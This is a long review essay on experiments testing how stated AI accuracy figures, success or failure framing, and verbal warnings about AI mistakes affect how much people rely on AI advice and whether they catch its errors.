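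People who were told the AI's accuracy also often relied on it too little. Those whose adviser was right 60% of the time got about 37% of their first guesses right, so they would have done much better by always copying it. But their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, so they may have seen no reason to switch. People told that their adviser was right only 20% of the time still switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts, even though picking one of the three contestants at random would have been more accurate.

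The disclosure was also more informative than any a real developer could provide, because it gave the AI's accuracy on the exact five transcripts in front of the participant. Published error rates are measured on other people's questions.

### Whether people understand the percentage

People might underuse an accurate system because they do not understand what its accuracy figure means. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report that people in Yin and colleagues' first experiment agreed with the system about 75% of the time when given no accuracy figure, and only about 80% of the time when told it was 90% or 95% accurate. To test whether misunderstanding was the cause, they measured people's numeracy and tried explaining the figure with analogies.

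The 281 participants in the main study decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. One group of 87 saw only the recommendation, and another of 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the figure with an analogy that compared the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains. The system was right on seven of the ten applications.

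The figure had no significant effect on agreement, switching or any other measure of reliance. Participants' final accuracy was 54% without it and 55% with it. The analogies lowered accuracy to 48%. All three groups would have scored 70% by copying the AI's answers.

Numeracy made no significant difference either. The least numerate quarter of participants agreed with the AI on 71% of applications and the most numerate quarter on 69%. This is compatible with Sagara's finding that less numerate people are more easily misled about figures in product claims, because people can misremember a figure without having acted on it. The experiment by He and colleagues also relied on participants' ratings of their own numeracy, which averaged 4.5 out of 6, so the sample may have included few people who struggle with percentages.

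Participants rated the analogy to French trains only 2.4 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.7 for the weather forecast, and several complained that they had never taken a French train. Analogies can also bring in unrelated opinions. One participant distrusted the AI because they distrusted weather forecasts. People who knew the subject of their analogy well felt that they understood the system better, but they did not make significantly better decisions. He and colleagues think the analogies reminded people that the AI could be wrong, but this is hard to confirm because neither agreement nor switching fell significantly. In a second study, 248 people each saw analogies from all three subjects, and the analogies again did not produce appropriate reliance.

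He and colleagues conclude that people probably underuse AI because they overestimate their own ability. They did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, but the confidence ratings in the game-show experiment support this explanation. If it is right, explaining the AI's error rate more clearly will not help much, and people need to know their own error rate as well. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that people attempt a task themselves before using a model, so that they can judge how good they are at it.

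The study by He and colleagues is limited evidence that accuracy figures never affect reliance. It tested only one stated accuracy, 75%, and Yin and colleagues had already found that stating 60% or 70% had much the same effect as giving no figure. He and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one.

### Success and failure framing

People often respond differently to "wrong 20% of the time" than to "right 80% of the time", although the two are equivalent. In an experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50% success rate than when told it had a 50% failure rate. Lacson and colleagues found a framing effect with automation too. Describing a diagnostic aid as 80% correct rather than 20% incorrect changed how people used it to look for a target letter among other letters.

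Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing*, gave people an AI's suggestions about what to keep for survival in a desert, with a success rate, a failure rate or no performance figure. People accepted the suggestions more, and thought them more reasonable, when they had no figure. According to Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the two figures were 80% accuracy and a 20% error rate, and Kim and Song found no difference between them. In a later experiment with 120 people, Kim and Song again found that trust was higher without a figure.

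Kim and Song's 2020 study also varied whether the message came before or after the participant's decision. People judged the AI's suggestion more reasonable when the message came first. This does not show whether disclosure works better before the AI's first mistake than after it, because the timing was relative to the participant's decision. The result may still matter for comparing studies, since He and colleagues and Bhattacharya and colleagues showed the figure only after people had committed to an answer, when they may have been more reluctant to change it.

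Vicente and Matute tested framing in a task with a high risk of overreliance. In their first experiment, 175 Spanish-speaking students played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and students had to judge which colour was more common. An AI labelled the first 60 images positive or negative, and mislabelled only the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Students then classified 25 more images without the AI.

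Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The actual error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20% to make it easier to understand. The AI made no errors in the first ten images, so the groups given a figure had read it well before they saw a mistake. The table gives each group's error rate on the 40/60 images, first with the AI's wrong recommendation and then without any recommendation.

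| What students read | Number of students | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 80% correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors protects people more than emphasising its accuracy. The averages fit that conclusion, but the evidence for a difference between the two framings is weak. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, in the second half of the assisted phase. Comparing the two framings directly in that half gave *p* = .997, although the test was conservative because it corrected for many comparisons. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations for the whole assisted phase gives a 95% confidence interval from about five percentage points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 points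 in favour of "20% wrong", which is compatible with no framing effect or quite a large one.

Neither study demonstrated a difference between the two framings, so the disagreement with Kim and Song is smaller than it looks. In both studies, people who received a figure tended to follow the AI less. The measures also differ, since Kim and Song measured how far people accepted suggestions overall, while the error rates in the table count only wrong recommendations. Lacson and colleagues' result is a reason not to dismiss framing, but measuring a difference of a few points would take a larger experiment than Vicente and Matute's.

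Vicente and Matute's results are more encouraging about discrimination, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The AI was right on images with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, which were about as hard to judge as those it got wrong. On these images, the "20% wrong" group made errors 7% of the time, compared with 5% for the group given no figure. The signal detection model would predict about 14% if students had become warier of every recommendation without discriminating better. Being told the AI's error rate therefore seems to have prompted some of them to look harder at the images. This is only suggestive, because the calculation uses group averages, which hide large differences between individuals. The students could also check each recommendation against an image they were already able to judge, and somebody who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has no such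 check.

After the AI was removed, students who had been given no figure still misclassified 19% of the 40/60 images but only 3% of the 60/40 ones, so they had apparently picked up the AI's bias. The groups that had read a figure misclassified fewer of the 40/60 images, but none of the differences between groups in this phase was significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how they classified new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

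At the end, students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group with no figure came closest to the truth, with an average of 22%, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. The 35% average is strange because those students had read that the AI was wrong only 20% of the time. Their answers also varied much more than the other groups', so a few may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate. The group with no figure had the best estimate but followed the most wrong recommendations, so knowing roughly how often an AI errs, at least by the end of a task, is evidently not enough to catch its errors.

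In their second and third experiments, Vicente and Matute replaced the figure with a general warning in words.

### False alarms and missed targets

Systems with the same error rate can make different kinds of errors. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed, with an automated aid that drew a box around anything it identified as a mine. The aid was wrong on 17 of every 100 images in both settings tested. In one setting, the errors were six false alarms (12% of the images without a mine) and 11 missed mines. In the other, they were 12 false alarms (24%) and five missed mines.

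Half of the participants learned the aid's false-alarm rate before each set of images. They trusted the aid more than the others did (*p* = .040), and their trust was about the same at both rates. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, while informed participants did not change significantly. But knowing the rate did not help them tell mines from other objects.

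This seems to contradict Kim and Song, whose participants trusted an AI less when they received a performance figure. One explanation is that Knocton and colleagues gave a reason for the errors along with the figure. They explained that a setting with fewer false alarms might also find fewer mines, and this explanation could have made the aid seem better designed. The researchers also told everyone, including the comparison group, that the aid was imperfect and showed them examples of its errors. The experiment therefore tests what a figure and an explanation together add to that general warning, and it cannot separate the effect of one from the other.

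The script also shows how a correct rate can mislead if it is described as a percentage of the wrong total. It gave the false alarm rate as 12% or 24% "of the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine, which were half of all images. Anyone who took the wording literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

A similar problem could arise with a chatbot. "Wrong 20% of the time" might mean that it invents answers to 20% of questions, or that it refuses 10% and invents answers to another 10%. Users can see a refusal immediately, but they need to check for invented answers. If the developer gives only the combined rate, users cannot tell how much to check.

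### Choosing between AI systems

An error rate might be more useful for choosing a system than for deciding when to believe its answers. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people classified skin-lesion images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each of 30 decisions, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

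With no disclosure, people saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90% for each system. All the good systems and a third of the bad ones had the higher label. Those bad systems represented ones that do well on tests but badly in use. With full disclosure, a second label, for data quality, showed with certainty which systems were good. Only 30 people received full disclosure, all of them in a market with nine bad systems.

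Accuracy labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they made people much less likely to delegate to a bad system. People with accuracy labels got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than people without them when three systems were bad, and about 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, there was no significant gain.

The labels became less useful as bad systems became more common, because the same "90%" label meant something different in each market. The table shows how often a randomly chosen system with the higher label would be right.

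| Bad systems out of ten | Systems labelled 90% | Good systems among them | Average actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier research that people working alone would get about 55% right. On that assumption, people in the worst market would do best to ignore the labels and never delegate. A user comparing chatbots faces a similar problem if only some developers' test results predict performance on the user's own questions.

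Full disclosure raised earnings by the equivalent of three right answers in every ten, compared with no disclosure. But participants still delegated only 57.7% of decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. This reduced their earnings by the equivalent of about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but they could not distinguish these explanations in the experiment.

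In the experiment, either every system in a market had a label or none did, so it does not test Yu's finding that a product with an unfavourable figure can lose out to one with no figure.

### Why figures raise reliance in some studies and lower it in others

Bhattacharya and colleagues' model fits several of these results. In the speed-dating experiment, people given no accuracy figure behaved much like those who had read 60% or 70%, while figures of 90% and 95% raised reliance. In the game-show experiment, people expected 60% accuracy, and figures of 20% and 40% lowered reliance. The 75% figure used by He and colleagues may have been too close to what people expected to make a difference.

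The tissue task fits too, if we compare the AI's accuracy with people's own. Students found most of the images easy, so an AI that was wrong 20% of the time did worse than they did. A model with the same error rate would have done better than the speed daters. This is why He and colleagues' point about self-knowledge matters.

Kim and Song's result is harder to explain this way. A figure of 80% should have lowered acceptance only if people expected the AI to be more accurate than that, and there is no obvious reason to expect that on a desert survival task. Seeing any figure, even a good one, may instead remind people that the AI can be wrong. But this alone can't explain both results, because it would predict lower reliance in the speed-dating experiment as well. Both the reminder and people's prior expectations could matter, with the reminder having the larger effect when the figure is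 close to what they expected.

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people how accurate they think an AI is, then telling some of them a figure slightly above their estimate. If reliance fell, the reminder would be the better explanation. But asking for an estimate could itself change how much people rely on the AI. In a smaller version of their experiment, Bhattacharya and colleagues had people predict the AI's accuracy before seeing its guesses, and this changed how often people switched to the weakest adviser.

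### What the results can show about language models

The researchers assigned the main disclosures at random, so differences between groups are good evidence that the disclosures changed behaviour in these tasks. The results are harder to apply to chatbots because the speed-dating, loan, tissue, sonar and market experiments used real or simulated classifiers, which produce a label such as "positive" or "reject". A language model usually gives reasons as well, and a plausible explanation might outweigh a figure the user read earlier.

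In the game-show experiment, participants saw only which contestant GPT-4 had picked, and could not read its reasoning or ask it questions. The result is therefore good evidence about how people use a stated accuracy when deciding between two unexplained answers, but much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a fluent argument for the wrong contestant.

Chatbot users may also have different expectations. The participants who expected 60% accuracy were thinking about an unusual task, spotting liars in old television transcripts. A truthful error rate might reduce reliance more among users who expect a chatbot to be nearly always right about everyday questions, because the stated accuracy would be further below what they expected. The effect would be smaller for people who have already found the chatbot unreliable.

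The error rates in these experiments are also high by the standards of some current uses. The lowest stated rate was 5%, in the speed-dating study, and in several experiments it was 20% or more. At an error rate of 1%, a user could check dozens of answers without finding a mistake and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, even if a wrong answer would do serious harm. These experiments give no direct evidence on whether telling users of a rate that low would keep them alert or lead them to stop checking.

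## Experiments that warn users in words

In Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, a warning without a number should change a user's decision only if it lowers the accuracy they expect from the AI. Many people already know that AI makes mistakes, so such a warning may not lower their expectations, though it could still remind them to check. Researchers have tested warnings ranging from a single line to a set of cards with sample errors, and only some of these helped people reject wrong answers.

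### A line after the answer

ChatGPT has carried the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this notice on a misleading article. They had used ChatGPT to write the article, a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everybody. In their first experiment, 603 Americans in six groups read an article and then rated their agreement with seven statements about economic policy from 0 to 10. People who read the misleading article agreed more than people who read an unrelated piece about a radio host, and adding the notice made no detectable difference. In a Bayesian test, the data were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. The notice also did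 not significantly lower trust in AI-generated information.

The notice appeared after the article, so it was a reminder rather than an advance disclosure. No group read a sound article about economics, so the experiment did not test whether the notice would make people doubt one.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a slightly longer line, which did better. The line appeared under every piece of advice and reminded people to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the model might not know the full context. In the experiment, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, where the advice was wrong half the time,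 people who saw the line accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than people who did not.

The significant result was for the ratio between those two acceptance rates, which can be misleading. Somebody who accepts 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.3. If they become warier but no better at telling the two apart, and accept only 60% of right advice, signal detection theory predicts that they will accept about 37% of wrong advice. The ratio then rises to 1.6. This problem doesn't affect the result for the line, because acceptance of right advice went up. Two other interventions, highlighting the model's most uncertain words and withholding its final answer, also raised the ratio, though not significantly, and people who saw them tended to accept less right advice.

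On the bean estimates, people who saw the line moved less towards the AI's number but were no better at judging when to move. Even on the logic questions, their final accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no line. Across all the groups, accuracy on those questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after the advice. It would have reached 62.1% if participants had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had given it.

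In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a similar warning in spring 2024 on 199 students taking a database course at a Canadian university. The students answered a question from a marked assignment, then revised their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check it. The tutor did poorly on this question, and on average students lost marks by consulting it. Out of a possible 1 mark, those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 and the others lost 0.14. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .06).

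The smaller loss could have come from blanket caution, since a student who ignored the tutor completely would have lost nothing. The experiment has no separate result for cases where the tutor's advice was right. The reminders also came from an extra instruction in the tutor's system prompt, the standing text that guides a model's replies, and that instruction may have changed the replies in other ways. Students who saw the reminders wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which is one sign of more careful use.

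These students were wary from the start and rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7. But after they consulted the tutor, their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale, while their marks fell. When asked what else they wanted to know about the tutor, many requested statistics on its accuracy, and one suggested a percentage for each answer.

### A warning before the task

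In their second and third experiments, Vicente and Matute replaced the 20% figure from the first with a general warning. In the second, 198 people classified tissue images with an AI's help. Everybody first read that such systems can help to reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". As before, the AI mislabelled ten of the 60 images, but this time the mislabelled images were the ones with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones.

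On the images that the AI got wrong, warned participants made errors about 17% of the time and unwarned participants about 30%. On the opposite images, with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, the AI was right and both groups made errors about 6% of the time. Under the signal detection model, the warned group would have made errors on about 13% of those images if the warning had only made people warier. The one-sentence warning therefore seems to have made some people look harder, much as the figure had. After the AI was removed, warned participants still made fewer errors on the kind of image it had mislabelled, about 14% compared with 28%.

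The third experiment tested the same warning with 243 people, and the benefit almost disappeared. On images that the AI got wrong, warned participants made errors 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35%, which is not a significant difference. A third group of 78 people, who worked without the AI, made errors on only 4% of these images. The AI did help with the images it got right, on which people working alone made errors 13% of the time and people with the AI 3% to 5%.

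After the AI was turned off, error rates on the images it had mislabelled were 15% in the warned group, 24% in the unwarned group and 6% in an unaided group that had never had its help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unaided group. But testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, which did not differ significantly.

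The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. A rough calculation that combines their published averages and standard deviations suggests that the warning reduced errors by about nine percentage points on images the AI had mislabelled (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). Even with a 16-point reduction, warned participants would still have made far more of these errors than people with no AI.

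In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), researchers warned some of 208 Korean adults about hallucination, in which an AI makes plausible but false statements. Warned participants accepted less false information than unwarned ones, with averages 0.45 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.45). If the scores followed a normal distribution, about two thirds of unwarned people accepted more false information than the average warned person. The groups showed no detectable difference in accepting true information (*p* = .91).

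The reduction came mainly from people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. The elaboration likelihood model would predict this if the warning prompted people to examine the statements. If the warning had simply made people distrust AI, they should also have accepted less true information.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave a more forceful instruction and found no benefit. They ran four small experiments with 131 German speakers in all. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Everybody did the task alone in one session and with a simulated AI in a later one. The AI was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, before returning to 90%.

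All participants were told that the AI performed well but could make errors. The sceptical group was also told that some errors might be obvious to a person, that intuition was useful for spotting the others, and to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted 44% of wrong advice and 85% of right advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group. When the AI contradicted a participant's earlier answer, both groups switched to the AI's answer about a third of the time when it was wrong and three quarters of the time when it was right.

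The researchers also measured how much the advice changed each person's d′, the measure of discrimination, from the first session. Right advice raised it by about 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. If the instruction had any effect, it slightly reduced the benefit of right advice.

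However, the comparison group had also learned that errors could occur. The experiments therefore tested whether urging people to be sceptical adds anything to a general warning, and they aren't evidence against the general warning itself. When the AI's advice got worse, reported distrust rose less in the group urged to be sceptical, so the instruction may have prepared them for the decline. That made no visible difference to how they used the advice.

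### Explaining why AI makes mistakes

In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, one group read a longer warning, of 174 words, before the article on trickle-down economics. The warning explained that AI systems make errors because they learn from text containing human biases and cannot tell accurate from inaccurate information when they write. It lowered trust in AI-generated information, which ChatGPT's short notice had not significantly done, but the article influenced these readers as much as it influenced people who had read no warning.

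Spearing and colleagues call this passage a source-focused inoculation. In McGuire's terms, it is closer to detailed forewarning, because it did not rebut any of the arguments readers were about to see.

The second experiment, with 620 people, tested the warning under more favourable conditions. The new article contained invented experts, conferences and statistics, and the warning, now 301 words long, explained that AI can invent such evidence. Instead of the warning, another group read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. A further group read both.

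The correction significantly reduced the article's influence (*d* = 0.36). The warning again lowered trust, but its effect on the article's influence was smaller and not significant (*d* = 0.25, *p* = .071). The two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = .41), so these results do not establish that correcting people works better than warning them. People who read both the warning and the correction were influenced less than people who read only one, and they did not agree with the seven statements significantly more than people who had never seen the article.

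Spearing and colleagues suspect that the warning made people sceptical without giving them the knowledge to find the flaws. Another possible reason is that readers may have paid little attention to the source, so discrediting it could not have changed much. In both experiments, the article was about equally persuasive whether its byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

Shin's *Misinformation and Inoculation* (2024) combines inoculation theory with Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. An inoculation message might lead people to evaluate a chatbot's answers more systematically, or it might only give them a new rule of thumb, such as "don't believe chatbots".

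Shin found that inoculation messages reduced the harm that a chatbot's misinformation did to people's interaction with it. Shin starts from the premise that wrong answers make people resist AI services and slow their adoption, so this effect is closer to preserving users' trust when the chatbot fails than to protecting them from false answers. A message could preserve trust and still leave users believing the misinformation.

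Shin and Akhtar studied inoculation messages delivered by AI chatbots and report evidence of what they call cognitive immunity to misinformation. The effect on trust is harder to predict when a chatbot delivers the message. Users who take the message seriously have a reason to doubt the chatbot, but disclosing its own weakness before others do could also make it seem more honest.

### Showing people sample errors

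Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested the most detailed warnings, on 500 American adults. The baseline group of 116 saw only the notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards, each of which briefly explained one risk of language models, gave an example of a bad answer in a health conversation, and explained why the answer was inappropriate. These participants rated each risk's importance, said whether they had already known about it, and then wrote down their thoughts.

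The cards came in four versions. Two described general risks of language models and two described risks specific to health, but all four used health examples. One version of each kind began with extra cards on how the models work, which explained, for instance, that they generate text by probability and that their sources are hard to trace. The cards came closer to inoculation in McGuire's sense than any of the other warnings, because they paired bad answers with explanations of what was wrong with them.

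Everybody then saw the same five health conversations, with previously collected ChatGPT answers, and filled in a questionnaire. Trust in language models for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen cards and 3.13 in the baseline group (*d* = −0.45). The cards about health risks lowered trust more than the general ones did (*d* = −0.26). Explaining how the models work may have lowered trust a little further, but that effect was not significant (*d* = −0.21, *p* = .071).

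Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model for health information. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with cards and 3.97 without, a difference that was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the one they expected. In their comments, participants often said they would verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how. Some decided that the examples did not apply to them. One thought the answers were much worse than those of any AI they had used, and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT.

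The cards' effects varied with people's AI literacy, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions, one on what a language model is and one on how to treat the information it provides. In the baseline group, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among these people, bringing it closer to everyone else's. Only people with high AI literacy were more confident about when to rely on the models with the cards than similar people in the baseline group.

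People with a low need for cognition were less confident after seeing the cards than their counterparts in the baseline group. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that warnings can confuse people who do not enjoy working through complicated information. Lower confidence may not be a bad outcome, though, because people who know little about language models but are sure when to rely on them probably ought to be less sure.

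These differences came from ten exploratory tests, three of which were significant. After a strict correction for multiple tests, only the link between AI literacy and confidence (*p* = .001) would remain significant. The links between AI literacy and trust (*p* = .033) and between need for cognition and confidence (*p* = .019) need to be replicated. The Korean experiment makes the latter link more plausible because need for cognition mattered there too, although it measured belief in false statements rather than confidence.

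The effect of the cards also varied by use. Compared with the baseline group, people who had seen them were less inclined to prefer a language model to an ordinary web search for medical questions (*d* = −0.29) and for help with living with an impairment (*d* = −0.30). The cards made no significant difference for therapeutic support, healthy living or emotional companionship, and people preferred the language model for companionship whether or not they had seen cards. Evidence that a chatbot gets facts wrong is probably less relevant to people who mainly want emotional support.

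Every group received some warning, so the experiment shows only what detailed cards add to a generic disclaimer. Participants rated their trust soon after reviewing a series of AI failures, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They never had to identify a wrong answer, so it is unknown whether the cards would have helped them do so.

### Whether people can check the answer

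Spearing and colleagues' explanation, that readers lacked the knowledge to find the flaws, may apply to other experiments. A warning can motivate people to check an answer, but it seldom gives them the ability to do so. If this explains the mixed results, warnings should work best on tasks that people can do well by themselves.

| Task | Performance without AI | Effect of the warning on wrong advice |
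|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, second experiment | Not measured, but at least 94% right in earlier studies | Errors fell from about 30% to 17% |
| Tissue images, third experiment | 96% right on the images the AI got wrong | Errors of 32% with the warning and 35% without |
| Shapes and fake images | About two thirds right | 44% accepted with the instruction and 46% without |
| LSAT logic questions | 36% right | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted |
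| Beans in a jar | Wrong by 46% on average | No clear improvement |

The results do not match the prediction. The tissue images were easy, yet the warning helped in one experiment and hardly at all in the next, while on the logic questions it helped people who were usually wrong by themselves. Part of the reason may be that solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills. GPT-4o gave reasons for its answers to the logic questions, and a reader who could not have found the right option might still notice a bad argument for the wrong one. People had much less to check in the bean task, where many of the beans were hidden in the photographs. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave the same warning to the same people in both tasks, which makes theirs the best comparison available, although they had to measure reliance differently for each.

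*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Those who noticed such signs of unreliability engaged with the answers more thoroughly. A warning could lead people to look for these signs, but they would find none in a coherent explanation of a wrong answer.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who could classify the images almost perfectly still followed the AI's incorrect answers about a third of the time, even after reading that it might be wrong. Vicente and Matute suggest that people sometimes go along with an AI against their own judgement because they would be held accountable for a mistake made by contradicting it. A warning that AI is fallible does not remove that incentive.

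### Specific warnings and repeated ones

Giving users a specific error rate had about the same effect as a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" in Vicente and Matute's first two experiments. The "20% wrong" warning reduced errors on the images the AI mislabelled by 16 percentage points, and the general warning reduced them by about 13. This is only a loose comparison, because the experiments had different participants and images, but it gives no sign that stating the rate did much more than remind people to look.

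Another way to warn users is to explain how the AI's errors arise. In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, such explanations lowered trust, but they have done little to make people reject wrong answers. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which Vered and colleagues told participants about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and told them they could overrule it. The participants still followed its wrong recommendations.

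The most specific message in any of these experiments was Spearing and colleagues' correction, which told readers that the article in front of them was misleading. It significantly reduced the article's influence, but it is not a realistic model for a chatbot warning, because a developer who knew which answers were wrong could correct them instead. A developer can know what kinds of error a system tends to make without knowing where they will occur, so the warning that AI invents experts and statistics is more realistic. That warning's effect on the article's influence was uncertain, but a larger experiment with a checkable task might detect an effect.

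How often people see a warning could matter as much as its content. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, at the start. They cite Metzger and colleagues (2024), who found that a disclaimer shown before a conversation with a language model did not change attitudes to its answers. Peters and Scharlau suggest that the repeated reminders in the classroom experiment may have worked better because they stayed in view. However, a single warning did work in Vicente and Matute's second experiment. Repetition also has a drawback, since people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect disclaimers to work best for new users or short interactions, and their participants saw the disclaimer only four times.

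### Lower trust and better error detection

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Long explanations lowered trust fairly reliably, but in Spearing and colleagues' experiments, trust fell without a significant change in the article's influence. Behaviour may also change without a significant change in trust. The warned students in the database course lost fewer marks than the others, though possibly by chance, and did not report significantly less trust in the tutor.

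Peters and Scharlau's results suggest why trust is a poor substitute for error detection. Participants who trusted the AI more gained more from its right advice (*r* = 0.38) and lost more to its wrong advice (*r* = −0.39). These correlations do not prove that reducing trust would reduce both the gains and the losses, but they are what one would expect if trust mainly determines how readily people accept advice. If so, the fall in trust that Zhou and colleagues found would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers about their health, but also fewer right ones.

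Warnings about misinformation are known to risk making people reject right answers too. *Echoes of Doubt* cites a 2020 study by Guess and colleagues in which warnings led people to misclassify true information as false. According to Vicente and Matute, Gaba and colleagues found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias. But the loss of right answers was small in the experiments on AI advice that counted them separately. There was a slight loss in Peters and Scharlau's sceptical group, and no clear loss in the Korean experiment, on the logic questions or in the tissue task. These warnings were mostly short and mild, and Zhou and colleagues' cards might have lowered trust more.

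Researchers could test this by showing people the cards and then asking them to judge a mix of right and wrong answers. This would be difficult with health questions because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, most people who look up health information do not know enough medicine to verify a language model's answers. A fairer test would let participants consult other sources, and would record which answers they looked up as well as which they believed.

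## Experiments that compare numbers with words

Vicente and Matute found that a stated error rate of 20% and a general warning reduced participants' errors by similar amounts, but they tested the two on different people. A proper comparison would assign people at random to the number or the words, and both would convey the same thing. Matching them is hard because readers disagree about what words for probability mean.

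### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

Two experiments on financial advice, published in 2019, indicate how widely readers disagree. In the second, 601 people read an adviser's forecast of whether a company's stock would rise substantially. Some read that a rise was "likely" or "unlikely", and the researchers asked them to turn the word into a percentage. Readers put "likely" at 63% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the answers followed a normal distribution, about a third of these readers put it below 44% or above 83%. Readers put "unlikely" at 48% on average, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

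Reviews of earlier research had put "likely" at about 70% and "unlikely" at about 20%. The average of 48% for "unlikely" is so high that some participants may have misread the question and given the chance that the stock would not rise. If so, their answers make people's understanding of the word look more varied than it is. But answers for "likely" also varied widely, and that question was harder to misread.

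Numbers avoid this problem. People tend to prefer receiving forecasts as numbers but giving them in words, which Erev and Cohen (1990) called the preference paradox. A developer deciding how to describe a chatbot is in the forecaster's position. The developer can easily defend "usually right" at almost any error rate below half, but one user may take it to mean right 60% of the time and another 95%.

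### Trust in figures that come with a range

Developers might fear that admitting any uncertainty will cost them users' trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) examined a similar fear about official statistics in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another group also read a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate and a statement that it had some uncertainty and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings.

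| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the figure | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain without significantly lowering trust in it. The verbal statement lowered trust in both the figure and the writers. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, the range had a small negative effect on trust in the figure (*d* = −0.15) and the verbal statement had a larger one (*d* = −0.55). For trust in the source, the effects were −0.03 and −0.21. In the fourth experiment, which used migration statistics, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall but responded to the uncertainty much as others did.

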